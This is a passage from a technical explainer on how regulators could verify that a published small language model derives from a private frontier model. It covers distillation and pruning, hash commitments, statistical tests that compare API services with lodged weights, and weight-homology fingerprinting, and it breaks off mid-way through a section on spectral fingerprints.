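# Verifying that a released small model derives from a claimed proprietary model

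## What it means for a small model to derive from a larger one

Companies that build large language models often keep their strongest models private and publish smaller ones. A published model is a file of weights, the learned numbers used to predict what comes next in a text. Anyone can download the file and run, study or alter it. A private model stays on its developer's servers, where outsiders can at most send it text and read the replies. Developers often describe the small model by reference to the large one. For instance, Google DeepMind's web page for its open *Gemma 4* models describes them as "built from Gemini 3 research and technology". The company does not publish the weights of the Gemini 3 models.

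Saying that a small model derives from a larger one could mean several things. Engineers might have built the small model from a subset of the large one's weights, trained it on the large one's outputs, or only reused some code and data. The difference hardly matters to someone choosing a model to run at home, but it matters a good deal when a law or a safety argument relies on the small model as a stand-in for the large one. A regulator then has two claims to test. The provenance claim is that the developer made the released model from a particular private model (the source model) in the way the developer describes. The fidelity claim is that the released model resembles the source model closely enough for some purpose.

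### How developers make a small model from a large one

The simplest route is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing model on new data. A developer who wants a small model can fine-tune a small checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the difference between the parent's weights and the child's as a "task vector" that encodes what fine-tuning changed. The child inherits its weights from the small checkpoint, so a larger model could have contributed only through the training data.

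Quantisation stores each of a large model's weights with fewer bits. The Gemma Team at Google DeepMind made quantised copies by training each model for about 5,000 further steps to match the original's output probabilities (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). The largest shrank from 54 gigabytes to 14.1, but it still has 27 billion weights because the copy keeps every weight in rounded form.

Pruning removes parts of a network. Mistral AI's *Ministral 3* (2026) describes an example. The company started from the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1 and removed the layers that least changed the size of the signal passing through them. It then rotated the internal representation into a space with fewer dimensions and discarded the least active columns of the feed-forward blocks. After retraining, the result was a 14-billion-parameter model, which the company pruned to 8 billion parameters and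 then to 3 billion. The remaining weights derive from the parent's, even though the rotation may leave none of them with its original value.

Deriving a small model this way takes less computing than training one from scratch. *Small LLMs* (2026) compares half-size models made both ways. Removing layers from a parent trained on 200 billion tokens (words or word fragments) and retraining on 50 billion gave a prediction error, or loss, of 2.54. A model of the same size trained from scratch reached 2.64 with 50 billion tokens and 2.49 with 250 billion. A developer who already owns the large model therefore has a reason to prune it, at least when cutting it by half. The same may not be true of much deeper cuts, and even Mistral's smallest model is 12.5% of its parent's size.

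Distillation, the last route, trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". By the account in *KDFP* (2026), Buciluă and colleagues introduced it in 2006, using synthetic data from a teacher to train classifiers, and in 2015 Hinton and colleagues recast it as matching the teacher's whole output distribution. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, write the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

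$$L(\theta)=\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{hard}}\big(g_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{soft}}\big(g_\theta(x),f(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here f is the teacher, g is the student with weights θ, x is an input and y is the correct answer in the training data. The hard term penalises the student for missing the correct answer, the soft term penalises it for departing from the teacher's output, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. For language models, the output at each step is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The soft term is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p·log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. If the teacher gives "Paris" 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1 while the student gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. It is zero when their probabilities match. Mistral's engineers got better results from the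 soft term alone than from tuned mixtures of the hard and soft terms. Google's engineers used a reduced version of the soft term, with 256 sampled vocabulary entries per token out of about 262,000.

A student can also learn from the teacher's text alone. *SODA* (2026) gives the standard loss for this case, −log q(y|x) averaged over the data, where y is the teacher's reply to prompt x. Training raises the probability that the student assigns to that reply. This is ordinary fine-tuning on a dataset written by another model, and many models have been trained this way. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *JetMoE*, fine-tuned the chat version of their small open model partly on dialogues that ChatGPT had generated. That chat model counts as "distilled from" ChatGPT on the loosest reading of the term.

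The teacher's weights appear in neither formula. Whether a student inherits any of them depends on how its own weights are initialized, which is a separate choice. They can start as random numbers, a pruned copy of the teacher, or another small model's weights. In Hugging Face's guide *Distilling 100B+ Models*, the teacher is Qwen3-235B and the student starts from the existing Qwen3-4B. The student's weights therefore descend from Qwen3-4B, not from the teacher, and the original Qwen3-4B is the baseline checkpoint, meaning the copy from before distillation.

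Real recipes combine these routes, so one small model can have several parents. Mistral pruned its Ministral 3 models from Mistral Small 3.1 and distilled them on that model's probabilities. It then used Mistral Medium 3 as the teacher for the instruction-following versions and Magistral Small 1.2 as the teacher for the 3-billion-parameter reasoning version. All the models also contain an exact, frozen copy of Mistral Small 3.1's image encoder. Ministral 3 therefore derives from one model in its weights and another in its behaviour, and a test could confirm either one while the developer's statement was about the other.

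### A proposal that turns derivation into a legal duty

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper from the AI company Martian, proposed that any laboratory releasing a frontier model should have to publish a small "analog" of it. Outsiders would do safety research on the analog and carry the findings over to the private model, a step for which the paper cites several transfer experiments. An analog model, in their definition, has

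- an identical or closely matching architecture family
- identical training data and optimisation objectives
- post-training by distillation from the frontier model
- between 0.5% and 5% of the frontier model's parameters.

One to three months after deploying the frontier model, the laboratory would release the small model with a model card, a general description of the training data, and training scripts or equivalent documentation.

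On checking, the proposal is brief. Laboratories would file standardised compliance reports, which national AI safety institutes might verify through audits. Upadhyay and colleagues do not say what an auditor would measure or what result would count as a failure. They also assure laboratories that they need not disclose fine-grained training data, and that the width of the size band will keep the exact scale of the frontier model ambiguous. An auditor would need both pieces of information. The definition breaks down into claims that call for different evidence:

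| Claim | Evidence a checker needs | Where the wording is loose |
|---|---|---|
| The source is the deployed frontier model | A fixed copy or record of that model | Developers update deployed models |
| Same architecture family | Both models' configurations | "Closely matching" has no stated limit |
| 0.5% to 5% of the size | The source model's parameter count | Total parameters, or those active at once |
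| Same training data | Data records from both runs | Same sources, or the same tokens in the same amount |
| Same objectives | Training code from both runs | Distilling during pretraining changes the objective |
| Distilled from the source | Training records, or traces of the teacher in the student | No minimum amount |
| Released within one to three months | Two dates | Which stage of a gradual rollout counts as deployment |

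The proposal doesn't say whether its size cap counts total or active parameters, so even the requirement that looks easiest to check is ambiguous. The two counts differ for the many large models that now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) lists the larger Inkling model at 975 billion total parameters and 41 billion active. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, which uses all its weights for every token, is 0.8% of the first figure and nearly 20% of the second. It would qualify as a lawful analog of Inkling under the total count but be four times too big under the active count.

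A requirement of "identical training data" is hard to meet even within one model family. Google trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 14 trillion tokens and the 1-billion-parameter version, released the same day, on 2 trillion. A sensible regulator would presumably accept a smaller quantity of the same mixture, but that condition is weaker and leaves room to dispute which part of the data the smaller model must be trained on.

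Apart from the release date, the rows of the table are claims about provenance, meaning what the developer made the small model from and how. No row requires the two models to behave alike. Fidelity matters only for the scheme's purpose. Upadhyay and colleagues call the analog "faithful enough to act as a proxy for its larger sibling" and list measures of analog fidelity as future work. A developer could therefore meet the whole definition and still publish a poor proxy. Mistral's 3-billion-parameter base model, whose descent is undisputed, scores 59.2% on the trivia test TriviaQA against its parent's 79.3%, yet it beats its parent on the mathematics test MATH by 60.1% to 55.8%. Resemblance doesn't prove descent either. Ministral 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B score 79.3% and 79.4% on the general-knowledge exam MMLU-Redux, although they come from different companies and have different parent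 models.

### What the budget implies

Upadhyay and colleagues estimate the cost of an 8-billion-parameter analog. That is 5% of the size of a 160-billion-parameter source model and 0.5% of the size of a 1.6-trillion-parameter one, so the example suits source models between those sizes. They allow 5,700 GPU-hours to train the analog from scratch, 1,000 to distil the frontier model into it and 700 for safety fine-tuning (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). With hosting, the total is $92,759, or about 0.1% of their assumed cost of a frontier model.

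Because the budgeted recipe trains the small model "from scratch", the model starts from random numbers and inherits no weights. The frontier model influences it only during distillation, which takes 1,000 of the 7,400 GPU-hours. If a laboratory followed this recipe exactly, a search for inherited weights would find nothing, and a regulator would be wrong to treat that result as evidence of fraud. A laboratory that pruned its frontier model instead would leave traces in the weights, but it would not have followed the budgeted recipe.

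The training figure is also lower than its source supports. Upadhyay and colleagues attribute their procedure to the JetMoE paper, but in that paper Shen and colleagues report 30,000 GPU-hours, over five times Upadhyay and colleagues' figure, for a model with 8 billion parameters, only 2 billion of them active. At the $12.29 an hour implied by the analog budget, 30,000 hours would cost about $369,000, raising the total to roughly $391,000. That is still around 0.4% of a frontier budget, so the argument that analogs are cheap still holds.

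The $93,000 budget is hard to reconcile with the demand for identical data. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that, on the same data, scaling laws make training cost roughly proportional to model size. An analog at 0.5% to 5% of the frontier model's size would therefore need about 0.5% to 5% of its training computation, which is five to fifty times the share they budget. They answer that the analog can share data annotation and training pipelines with the main run, but this reduces only the preparation work and not the GPU-hours. To stay near $93,000, a laboratory would have to train on much less data than its frontier model saw, or start from a small model it already had. Starting from an existing model could be good engineering, but it would make the claim "trained from scratch on identical data" untrue.

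### A developer who wants the test to come out positive

Most of the tests that a regulator could borrow come from disputes over stolen models. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual dispute, in which an accuser claims that a suspect's model is a copy of their own and a judge weighs the evidence. The evidence is often a fingerprint, a feature of weights or behaviour that identifies a model. In *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a copyright auditor compares a suspicious model with a victim's. Shi and colleagues built their distillation test out of concern about unauthorised cloning. The suspect in all these cases denies descent and may tamper with the model to hide it, so test designers have focused on traces that survive tampering.

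An analog model reverses the incentives, because the developer claims descent and benefits when a test finds a link. The developer also owns both models and writes the documentation. It might exaggerate the link to save money, as the budget suggests, or to benefit from its flagship's reputation. It might also want to publish something that reveals little. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a post of November 2026, treats distillation of its models by outsiders as a safety risk and sets out defences against it. A company with that view is understandably reluctant to release a model trained heavily on its best system's outputs, and could be tempted to comply in name only.

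Research on false claims has studied claimants in a different position from a laboratory vouching for its own analog. Liu and colleagues studied accusers who falsely claim ownership of other people's independently trained models. These claims succeeded against every ownership scheme the researchers tested, including on Amazon's image-recognition service. *FIT-Print* (2025) defines the same kind of attack, in which a developer registers fraudulent test samples that unrelated models will also pass. Shang and colleagues study a closer case, the "false lineage claim", in which someone presents a model as the parent of another party's model to take the credit. Their defence assumes that the claimant has no access to the true parent, does not know how the child was trained, and cannot alter the parent's records because a platform holds them. None of these assumptions holds for the laboratory, which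 trained both models and keeps the records itself.

In a theft case, a match that the suspect tried to erase is strong evidence, because the suspect had no reason to fake it. When the developer wants the match, the regulator has to ask what else could have produced it, and whether that would have been easier than doing what the developer claims. If a few hours of extra training on the source model's outputs is enough to pass the test, a pass shows no more than that training. A negative result is more informative than it would be in a theft case, because an honest developer has the records and every reason to produce them, and can explain, for example, that its small model started from random weights.

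The older tests, which were designed to detect hidden descent, still have one use in their original form. When a claim about a model's origin is false, it usually hides the model's real parent. For example, a laboratory might fine-tune another company's open model and present the result as a small analog of its own proprietary model. The open model is then an undeclared parent, as in a theft case, and the older tests are suited to detecting it.

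### Access, error rates and commitments

How much a test can establish depends first on the checker's access to the models. White-box access lets a checker read a model's weights and observe its internal workings, while black-box access only lets them send inputs and observe outputs. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* makes this distinction, and *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) cites results in which white-box fingerprints were clearly more reliable, because weights are fixed while outputs vary from one sample to the next. Anyone can read the weights of a released analog, but its source model offers an interface at best, unless a regulator compels more access. Shi and colleagues designed their test for this combination of access, but they tried it on image classifiers and image generators, not on language models.

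Whatever access the tester has, a test produces a score, which is hard to interpret without knowing how unrelated models score. Suppose the released model and the source model score 0.8 for similarity, and only one unrelated pair in a thousand scores that high. The p-value, the chance of a result at least this strong if the two models were unrelated, is then 0.001. A regulator has to decide in advance how small a p-value it will accept, and this threshold sets the rate of false positives, where the test reports a link that does not exist. At a threshold of 0.01, one unrelated pair in a hundred passes, so comparing a released model with a hundred unrelated candidates gives a 63% chance of at least one false match, if the comparisons are independent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier provenance methods for lacking such error control, and offers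 a procedure that returns a set of likely parents at a preset confidence level. *modelDNA* (2026), a public tool that compares samples of models' weights, gives no verdict when the evidence is real but weak. It also raises a flag only against an explicit statement of origin, which makes it one of the few tools designed to check such claims.

Liu and colleagues show how the choice of threshold favours one side. A judge can set it at the highest score that any independent model reaches, which makes stolen models easy to catch but lets false claims through. Or the judge can set it at the lowest score among known copies, which blocks most false claims but misses some stolen models. The second, higher threshold seems better suited to an analog, because nobody is trying to hide the model's origin. However, it can reject true claims from honest laboratories whose distillation left only a faint trace.

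Even a tiny p-value is evidence only against the hypothesis that the models are unrelated. Two models can be related through shared training data or a common ancestor without one deriving from the other. The p-value is also unreliable if a developer has tuned its model towards a known test, because the scores of ordinary unrelated models no longer indicate how often false passes occur.

Part of the remedy is to commit to models and evidence before anyone knows what the test will be. A commitment is a short code, typically a cryptographic hash, computed from a file. Changing a single weight produces a different code, so a developer who has lodged one cannot later swap the file unnoticed. The code reveals nothing useful about the contents of a file as large as a model. Liu and colleagues require accusers to lodge timestamped commitments to their model and their evidence, which stops an accuser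 from inventing evidence after seeing the suspect's model. In their study, false claims still succeeded because the accuser had prepared evidence in advance that many independent models would match. A laboratory could likewise commit to the weights of its source model before the regulator chooses any test inputs. The regulator would then know that the file had not changed, but not whether it held the model the laboratory's customers were using.

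## Establishing which proprietary model is meant

A test of descent needs one particular set of weights, but a name such as GPT 5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 refers to a product. A laboratory may run several checkpoints, compressed copies of each, and different system prompts (hidden instructions placed ahead of the user's text) under the same name, and it may change any of these without notice. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven chatbot systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, both through the chat website and through the API, the interface that programmers use. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Adding publicly circulated system prompts and varying the sampling settings did not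 reliably close it. The researchers could not tell whether both routes used the same weights, because providers do not generally reveal which checkpoint produced a chat reply.

This vagueness lets the developer of an analog model choose which model to call its source. "The source model" could mean the checkpoint that acted as teacher during distillation, the version on sale when the analog was released, or the version on sale when the inspector arrives. These may differ even if the laboratory is honest, since it might well have distilled from a checkpoint some weeks older than the one it deployed. A dishonest laboratory could wait and then name whichever of its internal models best resembles the analog, even a mid-sized model that no customer ever used.

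### A different model for the inspector

Auditors of online platforms already face this problem. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, consider a company that must give auditors a special interface but can put a compliant stand-in behind it and run something else for the public. They prove that an auditor who sees only the special interface cannot detect the swap, however many queries the auditor makes. Their remedy is a second source that the company does not control, such as the ordinary user interface. In their test on census data, 127 cross-checks within a budget of 750 queries gave a 70% chance of detection. They also say the auditor must estimate the normal rate of mismatch independently, because the company could overstate it to hide the manipulation.

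A company could also switch models after the inspection. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) describes a simple check for this, asking the audit questions again and looking for changed answers. But a new model can agree with the old one on those questions and differ everywhere else, and a language model that samples its words at random will change its answers even without a switch.

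The stand-ins these researchers studied had to look fair, whereas a stand-in for an analog's source model would have to look like the analog's parent. A developer could most easily achieve this by showing the inspector the real parent, whatever model that is, under the flagship's name.

### Committing to the weights

A commitment limits this freedom if the laboratory makes it early enough. With an ordinary hash function such as SHA-256, the procedure would run as follows:

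1. On the day it deploys a version, the laboratory hashes every file that determines the model's output, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (the table that splits text into tokens). It joins these hashes to a long random number and hashes the result.
2. It sends the final code to the regulator, who dates and signs it. The laboratory keeps the files and the random number.
3. At the inspection, the laboratory gives the inspector access to both, assuming the law or an agreement requires it.
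4. The inspector repeats the calculation. If the codes match, the files are the ones from deployment day.

These techniques are standard. *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (2021) describes a regulator who checks a model and signs the commitment to it, and *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes providers who publish a commitment and later open it for a regulator. The commitment includes a random number so that someone with a leaked copy of the files can't confirm they are genuine by hashing them.

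The timing of the commitment matters as much as the cryptography. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studied audits in which the provider sees the test data before committing to its model. By shaping its training data, a provider could pass an audit requiring 99% accuracy with a model that scored about 30% on fresh data of the same kind, even though the cryptography worked as designed. A laboratory that submits its hash only after learning how the regulator will compare the two models has a similar opportunity to cheat.

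Any change to a file changes its hash, so a copy that the laboratory has quantised to serve more cheaply will not match the lodged hash. The laboratory could lodge the conversion program along with the full-precision hash, so that an inspector can rerun the conversion and compare the results. This requires the conversion to be exactly repeatable. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) reports that Liu and Tsai have tested repeatability for compressed files on Hugging Face. Alternatively, the laboratory could lodge a commitment that preserves some of the geometry of the weights. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes one designed to let later verifiers link a checkpoint to an earlier fingerprint.

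A developer that wants a match can exploit a simpler weakness in commitments by submitting fifty hashes and deciding later which to open. The regulator therefore needs each hash tied to a product name and a period of service, and the statement accompanying the analog should name exactly one hash.

Even an unchanged file may hold a model that the laboratory never offered for sale. If the laboratory installed secure hardware, it could attest which file a running service uses. Otherwise, the inspector has to compare the file's outputs with those that customers receive.

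### Comparing the file with the public service

Suppose the inspector runs the lodged weights on a trusted machine, buys replies to the same prompts through an ordinary customer account, and asks whether both sets could have come from one model. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. The version that later work builds on comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, is

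$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

where y and y′ are replies from the reference file, z and z′ are replies from the service to the same prompt, and k counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. Say that two replies from the file agree at 12 positions out of 50 on average, two from the service also agree at 12, and one from each agree at only 9. The statistic, before scaling, is then 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. For identical models it would be about zero. To judge whether 6 is large, the inspector can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recompute the statistic. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high.

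Gao and colleagues' test compared two models using 25 prompts, with ten replies of up to 50 tokens from each model per prompt. At a 5% false-alarm rate, its median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% against changes such as quantisation and watermarking. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps. In summer 2024, they tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at under a dollar per audit, and flagged 11 as different from Meta's published weights. Resellers sometimes go much further than compressing a model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) documents a service sold as GPT-5 whose replies matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

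This test assumes that the service runs the lodged file, the opposite of the assumption in a test of descent. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. A small value is evidence against the laboratory's claim, while a pass means only that the inspector found no difference. Because the laboratory wants a pass, the most important number is the test's power, which is its probability of detecting a real difference. With too few samples, power is so low that almost any laboratory would pass.

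In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated a provider that sends only some requests to an 8-bit copy of a large Llama model. When the copy answered 20% of requests, the power of Gao and colleagues' test fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. For smaller models, power stayed below 20% even when the copy answered every request. Cai and colleagues also point out that a provider can recognise well-known benchmark questions and route them to the genuine model, so an inspector's prompts should be private and look like ordinary traffic.

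Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, improved on this by using the weights of the claimed model, which an inspector with the lodged file would have. They score each reply by how surprising the claimed model finds it:

$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here s is the surprise of each token (minus the logarithm of its probability), H is the expected surprise under the model at that point, and σ² is the variance. The model's own replies score near zero, while another model's replies tend to contain words that raise the score. The method first finds the one sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) that best centres the batch, then counts the replies that score above 3. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. In Mei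 and colleagues' comparison of the two methods, Gao and colleagues' test, adapted to tolerate the same variety of honest services, detected none of the 10% substitutions.

Mei and colleagues' method did worst in the test closest to the problem of versions. When up to a quarter of the longer replies came from the previous release of the same model, served on its developer's own platform, the method detected the substitution at most 7% of the time. They did not test a complete replacement, which would presumably be easier to detect.

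Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) address complete replacement in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* They send a service five prompts 50 times each, asking it to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, and compare how often it makes each choice. These 250 requests clearly separated 16 current models, including models from the same family, and an audit cost less than five cents on each of the four models they priced. However, a handful of choices is easy to imitate. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, cite a demonstration that a weaker model can be fine-tuned to pass fingerprinting audits. A match on a few known prompts is therefore poor evidence when the developer wants the models to match, and long replies to unpredictable prompts are much better evidence.

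### Compression, hidden prompts and chance

Honest services fail these tests too. Zhang and colleagues' test flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers offering the same model, because of quantisation and differences in low-level software. In Mei and colleagues' study, a service that openly added its own system prompt failed 79% of audits on short replies and 99% on longer ones, yet 4-bit copies passed nearly every audit on short replies. Miao and colleagues found that instructions about the style or format of answers made a DeepSeek model fail at least 99% of the time, with no change to its weights.

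So a failed test does not prove a swap, and the laboratory will usually have an innocent explanation. The inspector can check that explanation only by running the lodged file with the same prompt, settings and compression as the public service. When two versions of the weights were acceptable, Gao and colleagues flagged a service only if it differed from both. A regulator could extend this rule to a longer list of versions, but each addition makes the test easier to pass. This gives developers a reason to declare as many versions as possible, so the regulator should close the list at deployment.

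Random sampling is easier to handle if the laboratory cooperates. Repeating a request does not reliably reproduce the reply, even with deliberate randomness switched off, because the order of the arithmetic on a graphics processor varies with its workload. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 such runs of one prompt produced 80 different replies. In the method it proposes, the provider shares the random seed behind each reply. A verifier with the weights can then replay the reply token by token, and more than 98% of tokens match. If the provider has replaced the model with a 4-bit copy, the verifier is almost certain to detect it within 300 tokens. An honest laboratory loses little by agreeing to this, provided that it fixes the seeds before it sees the prompts.

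### What to lodge, and when

| When | What the regulator should hold | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Each version's deployment | Hash of the full-precision files, with product name and dates | Whether the inspected file is the deployed one |
| The same day, and at every change | Hashes of compressed copies, conversion programs, system prompts and sampling settings | Whether an innocent explanation holds |
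| Start of distillation | Hash of the teacher checkpoint | Which version the provenance claim concerns |
| Unannounced dates during service | Several hundred replies bought as an ordinary customer | Whether the public received that version |
| Release of the analog | Hash of the analog, and a statement naming one source hash | Which source the developer must defend |

Between these dates, the regulator can cheaply watch for unregistered changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) requests a single token at a time and tracks the probabilities the service returns for it. This detects changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. For services that hide probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) examines only the first token of each reply. Both methods compare a service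 with its own past behaviour, so they cannot identify the original model. If an inspector has already matched the service to a lodged file, they can show when that match may no longer hold.

The purchased replies matter most if the laboratory retires the source model before the inspection, because nobody can then query it through the public service. Retirement by then is likely when the analog arrives up to three months after deployment and the inspection later still. Mei and colleagues' method needs only text and weights, so an inspector could score the saved replies against the archived file years later. Mei and colleagues bought 200 replies for less than 16 cents. Stored answers to Miao and colleagues' multiple-choice prompts would also remain usable, because their comparison works equally well between saved answers from the service and fresh answers from the file.

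The laboratory must also keep the weights file. If it deletes the weights, the regulator cannot check the hash and can compare the analog only with saved text. If the weights survive but nobody saved any replies, the inspector can confirm when the laboratory lodged the file but cannot independently establish that customers ever used it.

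## Comparing the weights of the two models

An inspector who has a file that matches both the lodged code and the public service can compare its weights directly with those of the released model. This requires white-box access to both models, so if the source model is private, the comparison would have to run on the laboratory's premises or on a machine that both sides trust. The inspector looks for weights that the small model inherited and can often identify them with near certainty, but many honestly made small models have no inherited weights.

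### Why separately trained models do not match

A language model consists largely of layers of hidden units, each of which computes one number from the numbers it receives. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's output. No position in a layer is therefore better for a feature than any other, and the random starting weights determine where it ends up. Two laboratories could train on the same text and get models that behave alike, but unit 5 in one would be unrelated to unit 5 in the other.

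Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, explain this using the gradient, the slope that training follows to reduce a model's error. Rotating the model's internal coordinates doesn't change the error, so the slope in that direction is zero and the coordinates stay as they were randomly initialised. This argument is exact for simple optimisers but only approximate for the widely used AdamW. To test it, they trained four models of 291 million parameters, one for each combination of two random seeds and two datasets. Models from the same seed matched despite training on different data, but models from different seeds did not match even when trained on the same data.

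Fine-tuning starts from the parent's finished weights and usually changes them only slightly. Quantisation only rounds the weights, and pruning keeps some of the parent's units and layers. Models made in any of these ways keep arbitrary features from the parent's random initialisation, which an independent training run would not reproduce by chance.

The same experiment shows that these tests detect a common starting point, which could be a trained model or the same random numbers before any training. The difference rarely matters in a theft case, but a laboratory that trains both models controls both starting points and could start them from the same random numbers.

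### Tests with exact p-values

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this reasoning into a statistical test. Their null hypothesis is that the two models' weights are independent, as they are when training begins from independent random starts. The exact version makes two assumptions about one of the models, here called A:

- Shuffling the hidden units of A's random starting weights gives a start that was equally likely. Standard ways of initialising a network have this property.
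- Shuffling the units and then training gives the same result as training and then shuffling. This holds for common optimisers such as SGD and Adam. It would fail for a contrived one that used a different learning rate for each numbered unit.

If both hold, a shuffled copy of A is as likely an outcome of training as A itself. The test for a link with model B then runs as follows:

1. Measure how similar A's weights are to B's, for example by the distance between them.
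2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random, without changing its output, and measure the copy's similarity to B.
3. Repeat this T times, and count the copies that are at least as similar to B as the original was. Call the count k.
4. The p-value is (k + 1)/(T + 1).

If the models are unrelated, A's original order is no more likely to match B's than a shuffled one, so its similarity to B falls at a random rank among the shuffled copies. If B descends from A, the original order matches B's, and shuffling destroys that match. With 99 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. A regulator searching for an undeclared parent needs a smaller one, because each additional comparison raises the overall risk of a false match. Keeping that risk to 1% across 37 public models would take about 3,700 copies per comparison.

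Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem with a different similarity score. They match each unit of A one to one with its closest counterpart in B, then use a rank correlation to measure how well the matching preserves the units' original order. If the models are independent, the score follows a known distribution, so it can be converted directly into a p-value, and the p-values from different layers can be combined. They tested the method on 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. One descendant of Llama 2, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, over a third of the number used to train Llama 2. Four unrelated models compared with Llama 2 had p-values between 0.16 and 0.88, which is consistent with chance.

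The guarantee needs no assumption about B, so the owner of A can rely on it without trusting whoever made B. It is less reassuring for an analog, because the same developer made both models. Someone with both files could make the weights resemble each other after training, and the test would be correct to reject independence even though the small model had learned nothing from the large one.

The exact test also requires both models to have the same architecture and number of hidden units. An analog with at most 5% of its source model's parameters cannot meet that requirement. The test is still useful for comparing the analog with public models of the same architecture and size, one of which might be its real parent.

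### Models of different shapes, and the case of Llama 3.2

Zhu and colleagues compare models of different shapes by their activations, the values that hidden units take when a model processes text. Most current language models contain feed-forward blocks that compute two lists of values, called "gate" and "up", and multiply them entry by entry. Reordering one list without the other would generally change the output, so both have to stay in the same order. The researchers run the same text through both models and pair their hidden units twice, once by gate values and once by up values. The two pairings agree if the models are related, but disagree if they are unrelated, because each pairing is then close to arbitrary.

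This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its scores on 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be, while every related pair scored practically zero. The researchers also tried to remove the evidence from Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, by replacing its feed-forward blocks one at a time with randomly initialised blocks trained to do the same job. The new blocks still matched Llama 2. For models without gate and up values, the researchers first train a stand-in block that has them. A fine-tuned copy of GPT-2 tested this way against the original scored about 3 × 10⁻⁶¹.

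Comparing weights can show which parts of a large model a smaller one retains. Meta reported that it had pruned the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 from Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues compared every block of each small model with every block of the large one and linked those that scored below 0.0001. The links show which blocks Meta probably kept. Within linked blocks, the matched hidden units show which of the original 14,336 per block Meta kept when it cut the number to 8,192.

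Zhang and Goldstein traced the 1-billion-parameter version with a different method. The smaller model's 16 layers correspond to layers 0 to 5, 8, 11, 14, 17, 20, 23, 26, 29, 30 and 31 of the larger model. Meta apparently kept both ends of the network and every third layer in between. Comparing the two models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁹¹⁸.

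A result like this can be used to check what a developer says about how it derived a model. Zhang and Goldstein also found that SOLAR-10.7B consists of the first 24 layers of Mistral 7B followed by its last 24, as SOLAR's technical report describes. A regulator could ask a developer to declare in advance which layers it kept, then see whether the comparison recovers the same list. This test would be much harder to pass for a developer that had only made the two models broadly similar.

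Even so, Llama 3.2 1B has about an eighth of its parent's parameters, while the proposed analogs would have between a twentieth and a two-hundredth. A test that detects derivation after the smaller reduction may lack the power to detect it after the larger one.

### Spectral fingerprints

Instead of pairing units, a spectral fingerprint summarises each weight matrix by numbers that shuffling cannot change. A matrix stretches space by different amounts along a set of perpendicular directions, and those amounts are its singular values. *SELF* takes them from the attention layers, where two matrices, the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K, determine which earlier words the model consults. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, multiply the two together. Suppose someone disguises a model by shuffling its internal coordinates with a permutation P and mixing the attention values with an invertible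 matrix C, adjusting the rest of the model so that its output stays the same. The product becomes

$$(PW_QC)(PW_KC^{-\top})^{\top}=P\,(W_QW_K^{\top})\,P^{\top}$$

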